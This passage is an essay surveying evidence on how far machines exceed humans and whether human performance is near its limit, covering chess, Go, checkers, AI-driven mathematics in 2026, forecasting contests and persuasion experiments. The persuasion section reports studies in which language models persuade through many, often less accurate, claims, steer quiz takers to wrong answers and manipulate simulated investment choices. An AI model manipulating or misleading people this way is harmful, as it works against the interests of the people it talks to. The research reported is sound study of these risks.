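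Genewein and colleagues concede that their six limits do not settle whether a machine could cure ageing or restore the climate. None of them obviously rules out either, but they also do not show that intelligence would be enough.

### How much intelligence computation buys

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ceiling on an AI's abilities. A ceiling is conceptual if nothing higher is possible even in principle, as in noughts and crosses. It is practical if higher levels exist but something such as cost or energy keeps machines from reaching them. Ord thinks rapid growth would probably hit one or the other eventually.

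Growth so far reveals little about where the ceiling is. Suppose an ability *A* grows according to a standard equation for growth with a limit,

growth per year = *kA*(1 − *A*/*M*),

where *M* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the start. When *A* is a tenth of *M*, the growth rate is still 90 percent of *k*. An ability that was only ten times below its ceiling would look much like one that could grow forever.

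Ord also points out that recent models of self-improving AI often track how efficiently an AI uses computing power, because intelligence is hard to measure. These models can show how quickly the amount of AI work would grow, but they leave out how much more intelligent each AI would become.

More computing power adds little ability to a machine that only searches by brute force. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. With ten billion times as much computing power, a program could look only six or seven moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Chess programs improved much faster than this because programmers taught them to ignore bad moves and judge positions well. Genewein and colleagues argue that most gains in AI come from such improvements in search, which makes it hard to predict ability from computing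 power alone.

For language models the relation is more regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model reduced its average error in predicting text by about 11 percent. If the pattern held that far, ten billion times as much computing would reduce the error by 68 percent. But nobody knows how much a given drop in this error would improve an ability such as proving theorems. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in computing could produce exponential growth in abilities, only steady growth, or something in between.

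Their own definition of superintelligence suggests one possible unit. They define it as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Researchers could rate a machine by the size of the group it matches and how long that group would need. This would work for jobs such as writing software, where more people get more done, but not for problems that no group has solved, because nobody knows how many experts those would take.

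Researchers could take a more direct measurement by keeping the training method the same, increasing the computing tenfold at each step, and testing each resulting system on many tasks that skilled people have also attempted. Some of the tasks should have a known best result, as in chess endgames that computers have solved completely. On those tasks, researchers could see how much of the gap between the best human result and the best possible one each step closes. On other tasks, a system that stopped improving might have reached the best possible result, or only the limit of its training method.

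## How far machines have gone beyond the best humans

For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible result. But when a machine does better than every person, the best possible result must be at least as good as the machine's. Comparing machines with people also helps to interpret plateaus. When the best people stop improving at a task, they may have reached its limit, or only the limit of the ideas they have had so far.

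### Chess

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 in 2014 is the highest official chess rating any person has reached, and his more recent ratings have been around 2,840. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is rated about 3,650 on one of the main computer lists. Taken at face value, the gap of about 800 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.99, so Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in fifty.

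The two ratings come from different pools of players. Carlsen earned his against people, while the computer list is based on games between programs and is only loosely calibrated to the human scale, so the true gap could be quite different. Handicap games are a better check because they don't depend on ratings. A version of the program Leela, trained to start without one of its knights, has beaten grandmasters in fast games. A grandmaster who started without a knight against another grandmaster would almost certainly lose.

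People were improving only slowly at chess when machines passed them. Bobby Fischer reached a rating of 2,785 in 1972, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 97 points higher. Ratings from different decades are hard to compare, but the best programs' lead over Carlsen seems to be several times his lead over Fischer.

Elo ratings cannot show how close Stockfish is to perfect play. The best programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced ones. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player would mostly draw against Stockfish and so be rated only slightly higher.

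Computers have worked out the best possible result for every chess endgame with up to seven pieces. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played king and queen against a computer that had king and rook and defended perfectly from a database. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win, and perfect play would have won it in 31 moves. Browne failed to win within 50 moves, after which the defender can claim a draw. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. Even with four pieces on the board, a very strong player had fallen well short of perfect play, and practice closed part of the gap.

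Yann LeCun attributed people's weakness at chess to a lack of speed and memory. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a machine could play without looking ahead. They trained a neural network on 10 million games, using evaluations of the moves from the chess program Stockfish. The network evaluated each legal move without exploring any replies, and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, but this is still about grandmaster level. Much of chess skill therefore consists of judging positions well, although this network was trained on evaluations from Stockfish, which does look ahead.

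Some of that judgement can be taught to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human games, and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

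All four grandmasters did better on the second set. The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so practice or luck may explain some of the improvement. But the result suggests that the grandmasters had lacked ideas they were able to understand, as well as speed. That partly supports David Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be understood, though learning a few of AlphaZero's ideas doesn't enable anyone to beat it.

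### Go and checkers

Researchers have measured the human plateau in Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. They rated the player's move by how little it lowered the chance of winning compared with the program's choice.

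By this measure, the quality of professional Go play was nearly flat for decades. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Human play then improved. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. Some of the rise may come from players memorizing the openings that programs play most often.

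Go professionals study full time from childhood and compete for large prizes, so the long plateau was hardly due to a lack of effort. People were not close to perfect play in 2015, although the plateau made it reasonable to think they were. The programs are still well ahead. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite a two-stone head start.

The programs are not perfect either. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then fail to defend it in time. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit, so the best possible play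 in Go must be stronger than that of these programs.

Checkers is the main counterexample. Marion Tinsley, the best player in its history, lost only seven games in 45 years by the usual count. Two of those losses came in his 1992 match against a program called Chinook, which he won with four wins and 33 draws. In a 1994 rematch, they drew six games before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, announced in 2007 that his team had solved checkers. They had first worked out the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until every line they needed ended in one of those positions. They found that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a perfect program can therefore only draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes, and the former world champion Marion Tinsley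 made very few.

Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, chess roughly 10<sup>44</sup> and Go about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup>. It makes sense that people would come closest to perfect play in checkers, which has the fewest positions. But three games are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows how far the best chess and Go programs are from perfect play.

### Mathematics in 2026

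Some critics think results in games are misleading because few real tasks resemble games. Research mathematics is a harder test, since nobody knows in advance whether a problem has a solution that anyone can find. Mathematicians were still making progress before AI arrived, but famous problems took a long time to solve. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them take more than about 100 years to resolve. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve one problem from a list of 100 about every year and a half. The estimate is rough, partly because people may forget conjectures that turn out to be easy.

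Open problems in mathematics were resolved much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not its difficulty, and some of the solutions came from people working with a lot of help from AI, but neither point comes close to explaining such a large increase.

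On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

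#### A speed limit that did not exist

One result from the same month shows how experts can be wrong about a limit. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A better method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves inwards from both ends to look for a pair that cancels it. This takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

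Most experts thought no method could bring the exponent below 2. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes an unpublished draft from about two years earlier that gives the reasons. The main one was that many people had tried and failed, which, in the draft's words, "is not mathematical evidence". Researchers had also linked 3SUM to some 15 to 20 other problems, so that a faster method for one would give a faster method for all, but this did not show that no faster method existed.

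*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a faster method for 3SUM, which takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers. It also reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The gain is useless in practice, because even leaving aside constant factors, the new 3SUM method would halve the work only for a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. But experts had believed that the earlier limit was exact, when it reflected only the methods they had thought of.

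#### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 implies that the true count differs from the prediction by not much more than the square root of *x*. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version, in which the difference is at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. The weaker version allows the prediction of that count to be off by roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, and the full hypothesis allows only about 10<sup>12</sup>, apart from smaller factors.

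On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers spent the next day testing it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

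Few people had expected this so soon. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecast on Metaculus was the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before the announcement.

### New ideas, or familiar ones applied faster

These results put machines ahead of people at solving open problems. It is less clear whether the machines have insights beyond human reach or reason much as mathematicians do, but faster and with wider knowledge. Greater speed and knowledge would still make them more capable by Tegmark's definition, but only insights beyond human reach would suggest that there are thoughts people cannot have.

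Before the autumn, the second reading fitted well. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, noted that even the most impressive AI mathematics had so far applied known techniques. It said that an AI developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

The later results also use a lot of existing mathematics. The proof of the weaker Riemann result includes a new technique, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alpöge describes the proof of the full hypothesis as a descendant of an argument the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. The faster method for 3SUM came from an approach that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had already tried without success, using several known recipes for multiplying tables of numbers quickly.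 Claude got it to work with a recipe based on one from 1982.

Mathematicians mostly work by combining old ideas too, and we call it insight when one of them finds a distant use for a known trick. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they keep reusing. One of his own had worked several times in places he didn't expect. OpenAI's model used it, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

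Only 21 percent of the October results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by finding one case where it fails. We might expect most of them to be counterexamples if the machines had succeeded mainly by testing huge numbers of cases. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples for AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly below the share for human results over the past decade.

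The amount of computing used also suggests that the machine did not succeed merely by thinking more. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 0.75 to 15 million words. Someone talking at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take between two working weeks and ten working months to say that many. Mathematicians have spent longer than that on many of these problems. The comparison is loose, because people do much of their thinking without words, and OpenAI said that the weaker Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure. The machine also had thousands of problems to succeed at. Still, it seems to have achieved more with each month of thought than specialists usually do, perhaps because it knew more mathematics than any one of them.

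#### What came from people

That knowledge came from people, and the model could not have used Sauer's trick if he had not published it. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without human games, the systems that solved these problems built on earlier human work. Mathematicians do the same, so this doesn't distinguish machines from people. The dependence would matter more if machines stopped making progress once they had used up the ideas in the human literature.

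Machines also build on each other's results. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the weaker Riemann result. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the release. Alpöge's timeline for the full Riemann hypothesis begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later.

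Human guidance varied a great deal. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of its results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Alpöge gave Claude much more guidance. By his account, he had the two of them combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right counterpart to that setting for the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So an expert chose the direction for the hardest result, at least early on, but hundreds of other results apparently did not need one.

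People had also decided which problems were worth solving. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to stop asking, like spectators, what will happen to their field and to ask what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes this choice as a "final stronghold" for human mathematicians. The choice is a matter of authority more than ability, since by Tegmark's definition a machine is no less intelligent for working on goals that people chose. But recognising which questions will lead to further discoveries is an ability, and machines could be better or worse at it than people.

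#### Whether people can understand the proofs

It would also fit Deutsch's view if people can learn what the machines found. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) believes that the October papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use for many other things once they understood them. The 3SUM proof supports this, because people have already simplified and explained it.

The Riemann proof is a much harder case. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At a hundred pages a day, it would take almost seven years to read. Alpöge expects the proof to become far simpler, perhaps very soon. If it does, people will be able to understand it without help, even though they needed help to find it. If it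 is still enormous after years of effort, it will be an example of an explanation too big for one person to grasp, though a shorter one might still exist.

### Where people still lead

Explaining a discovery so that others can build on it is a large part of mathematics, and in at least one case people did this much better than a machine. Claude's original 3SUM argument reinvented parts it could have cited, left out many references, and was unreadable for non-experts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams fixed all of this and extended the result.

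People also learn from far less data than today's machines do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the gap at roughly 100,000-fold, in line with Ganguli's estimates. This gap matters most where nobody can supply more examples, as in a new job. It also suggests that machines still have room to improve, because a machine that learned as efficiently as a brain while keeping its present speed and breadth of knowledge would be much more capable than either people or current AI.

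Machines beat the best humans at some physical skills but fall short at others. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won most of its races against three champion pilots, on a course it had trained for. In 2024 a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people, but lost all its matches against advanced players. Machines do best where the task is narrow and they can practise millions of times in a simulator. Tidying an unfamiliar house is harder because nobody can accurately simulate all the objects, which vary endlessly and are often soft, slippery or fragile.

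The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers play checkers well than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to improve the senses and muscles than abstract thought, and progress in machines since then broadly fits this. But machines could just as easily be bad at physical tasks because they lack training data, so their poor performance is not by itself evidence that people are close to the best possible at these tasks.

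Long projects are the other main area where people lead. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, rated software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then found the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In early 2025 this was about an hour for the best system, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since. However, most of these tasks were self-contained and scored automatically. Starting a company or running a laboratory takes years, and much of the necessary knowledge is not written down.

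Small failure rates add up over such a long time. Suppose a system has a 95 percent chance of getting through a day's work without a serious mistake that it fails to notice. It would get through 20 days in a row about 36 percent of the time, and 200 days only once in about 28,000 attempts. People make many mistakes too, but they and their colleagues often catch them later. In mathematics, Lean can catch mistakes immediately, which helps to explain how a proof of 17 million lines could be correct when a much shorter plan for a business might go wrong.

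Machines have generally gone furthest beyond people where they can quickly and easily check whether an attempt succeeded, as in a game or a formal proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation than in those that need slow or expensive experiments. If this is right, people still lead in many areas because it is hard to give machines good practice there, and this difficulty has little to do with how well machines could eventually perform.

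The size of humans' lead over machines has been a poor guide to how good machines could become. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. At the time, even good amateurs could give the best Go programs a large head start and still win. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

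## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of whether humans are near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about geopolitical forecasting, and about persuading people to act against their own interests, before there were results to test it. They argue that good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error. If so, machines should stop improving soon after they catch up. Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

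### What a forecasting score can show

Forecasters give probabilities, so a single outcome is weak evidence of their skill. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

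Suppose an event really has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.21. No other answer has a lower expected score, so 0.21 is the irreducible error for this event. A forecaster who gives a probability of *q* has an expected score of 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)², which is 0.22 for someone who says 60 percent.

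Large differences in skill can therefore look tiny. In this example, a person who knows nothing and says 50 percent scores on average only 0.04 worse than one who knows the exact chance. Luck makes the difference harder to see. The forecaster who says 70 percent beats the one who says 60 percent by 0.07 when the event happens, but loses by 0.13 when it doesn't. They would have to forecast about 340 unrelated events of this kind before the average advantage of 0.01 was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

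The "true chance" also depends on what a forecaster could know. Someone who has read the national polls might rightly give a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning, while someone who has also read every local newspaper might rightly give 90 percent. Even if people make nearly the best possible use of the information they have time to collect, a machine could beat them by collecting more. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives an example from Preseen, a forecasting company de Neufville works with. Its AI read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board. Even a machine that had read everything would make some errors, because chaos limits any forecast.

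### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 39 superforecasters worked on 200 questions over nine days, first alone and later with the chance to see and discuss each other's forecasts. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

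Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from databases, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a certain 30 days. The other half comes from market questions, which the institute takes from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. One example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

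AI systems that enter later answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains how the institute adjusts for this. On a market question, it subtracts the market's score from the forecaster's. If the price was 80 percent and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 90 percent scored 0.01, for an adjusted score of −0.03. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates how hard each question was from the results of everyone who answered it. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on other AI models that link the two sets of questions.

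In October 2025 superforecasters still led GPT-4.5, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better), and Bastani and colleagues projected that machines would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute later moved that date back to spring 2027, as it explained in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up already.

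The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, makes forecasts with several language models and uses another model to combine them. The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

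These results are consistent with equality but don't establish it, since a small real difference could easily go undetected. The institute acknowledged that its results were more consistent with parity than with a machine lead. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time any AI had done so. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

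### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, rejected the announcement. The machines keep improving, but the human scores all come from July 2024. The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

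Good Judgment had raised other problems in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. People and machines had answered different questions, and many, such as those about share prices and temperatures, favoured whoever could process the most data. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while a basic project at the company has at least 16. A survey respondent quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that with enough AI systems trying every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

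The objection about data-heavy questions is strong, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics, and skill at extrapolating temperatures does not test it. The objection about repeated attempts would be decisive if a single system had narrowly come out ahead, but it is weaker when entries from several companies reach about the same level. As for teamwork, the superforecasters did have a group stage, though it was short.

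Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI, and the old scores would not reflect that. The institute planned a new round with them for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Good Judgment warned that the results of another round like the first would also go out of date. It proposed a contest in which people and machines could keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

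### People and machines on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids two of these problems by giving people and machines the same questions in the same season. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots both answered 99 questions on subjects including elections, geopolitics and business. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

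On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column of the table converts each score into a rough average difference in probability.

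| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | How much less probability the bots gave to what happened | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

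This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because the human forecasts are recent. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The results Metaculus has published since no longer support that.

The samples are small, however. In spring, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be the better one. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin.

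Although the teams performed about equally, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Combining forecasts helped the bots only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. In August, with the summer contest unfinished, bots held five of the top ten places. Luck can affect the rankings a lot when there are only a few dozen questions, but a year earlier de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

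### Whether anyone beats the market

If the best forecasters cannot improve on market prices, the prices may already be close to the best possible forecast. But it is difficult to compare AI systems with the market when the systems can see the prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the prices it was shown. Its 122 forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 were identical to them.

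*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts, measured how much seeing market prices helps models forecast. On its scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50 percent scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without prices and 68.1 with them. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

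Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about two of the other 85 entries would appear to beat the market by luck, even if all 85 were exactly as good as the market.

Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did appear to beat the market. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 on 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two entries without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

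There is better evidence that market prices can be improved. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of its forecasts and the market's did better than the market alone. Suppose, for example, that the true chance is 70 percent, the market says 60 and the AI says 85. The market's expected Brier score is 0.220 and the AI's is 0.2325. The average of the two forecasts, 72.5 percent, has a better expected score of 0.2106. If the market had already made the best possible use of the available information, adding the AI's forecasts should not have helped.

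Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a single case proves little. When the event happens, a forecast of 92 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0064, barely worse than the perfect score of 0, and a forecaster who is always overconfident will look very good whenever the likely outcome occurs.

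Trading profits are also hard to interpret. One founder told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander suggests that such bots make money partly because they can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, which no person has time to do. That advantage comes from speed and doesn't require better judgement on any one question. People whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

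### How to recognise a limit

Parity with humans does not show where the limit is. Machines that improve steadily must pass the human level at some point, and for a while they will look just like machines that have stopped there. The bots' small gain between spring and summer 2026 (p = 0.784) is consistent with either continued improvement or a plateau.

A clear machine lead would be much more informative, because it would show that people had not reached the limit. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, the machine would have to beat teams of trained people with simple tools. Part of its lead might come only from people's poor calibration, but machines are poorly calibrated too. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent, and improved them with a formula that moves them further away. A fair contest would correct both sides' forecasts in this way.

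Machines staying just above human level for years would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if systems with different designs and far more computing power all ended up with the same score. But a shared weakness could also produce this result, for example if the machines all read the same news or stay close to the same market prices. Researchers could check by combining the best machine, human and market forecasts. If the combination beat each of them, the machines would not have reached the irreducible error. De Neufville notes that bots currently cannot open some web pages that people can read, so at least some of their errors should be easy to remove.

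A decisive study would need thousands of new geopolitical questions, because one war or election can affect many answers at once. Researchers would hide market prices from everyone, compare AI systems with well-organised teams of superforecasters, and repeat the study over several years as the systems gained computing power.

Even then, nobody would know the true chance of each event. Researchers could get round this by adding questions about a simulated world, such as a detailed war game with random events. They could run it thousands of times from the same starting point and count how often each outcome occurred. This would tell them the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, so they could measure how close people and machines came to it. Skill at a war game may not carry over to real politics, but this would be the only part of the study with a known limit on accuracy.

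### Persuasion

The limit on persuasion depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Some people would refuse to hand over their savings whatever anyone told them, so even a perfect persuader would sometimes fail. Nobody can calculate how often, so researchers have to compare machines with people.

In the largest persuasion experiment, reported in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. After a short conversation with the most persuasive version, people's views had moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or 26 points among those who had initially disagreed. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The experiment included no human persuaders for comparison.

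Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Training it specifically to persuade did more, raising that effect by as much as half. These results show that the models had not reached a ceiling, but leave open whether the best human persuaders had.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. The human debaters had no special training, and the experiment again measured changes of opinion.

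Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the prediction. Their experiment had 1,242 participants, some of whom took a quiz and could earn a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human persuader. When the suggested answers were wrong, Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the human persuaders.

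The quiz takers who gave in to a wrong suggestion acted against their own interest, because they reduced their chance of a bonus. But they stood to lose very little, and they did not knowingly accept a loss, because they were mistaken about a fact. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no training. The result casts doubt on the prediction but does not refute it.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers reported studies with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model instructed to manipulate the participants changed some of their beliefs and choices, including simulated investment decisions, but had less success on health. The studies did not compare the model with trained human persuaders, so they don't test the prediction either.

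Researchers could directly test whether humans are near the limit of persuasion by recruiting experienced fundraisers, salespeople and negotiators. These persuaders and an AI would each try to get people to exchange a £10 payment for something clearly worth less, and the researchers would make up the loss afterwards. If the human persuaders succeeded with 10 percent of people, the study would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the AI succeeded with 15 percent. Some of the human persuaders should get a prepared file of facts and arguments, since the AI may win mainly by recalling facts faster.

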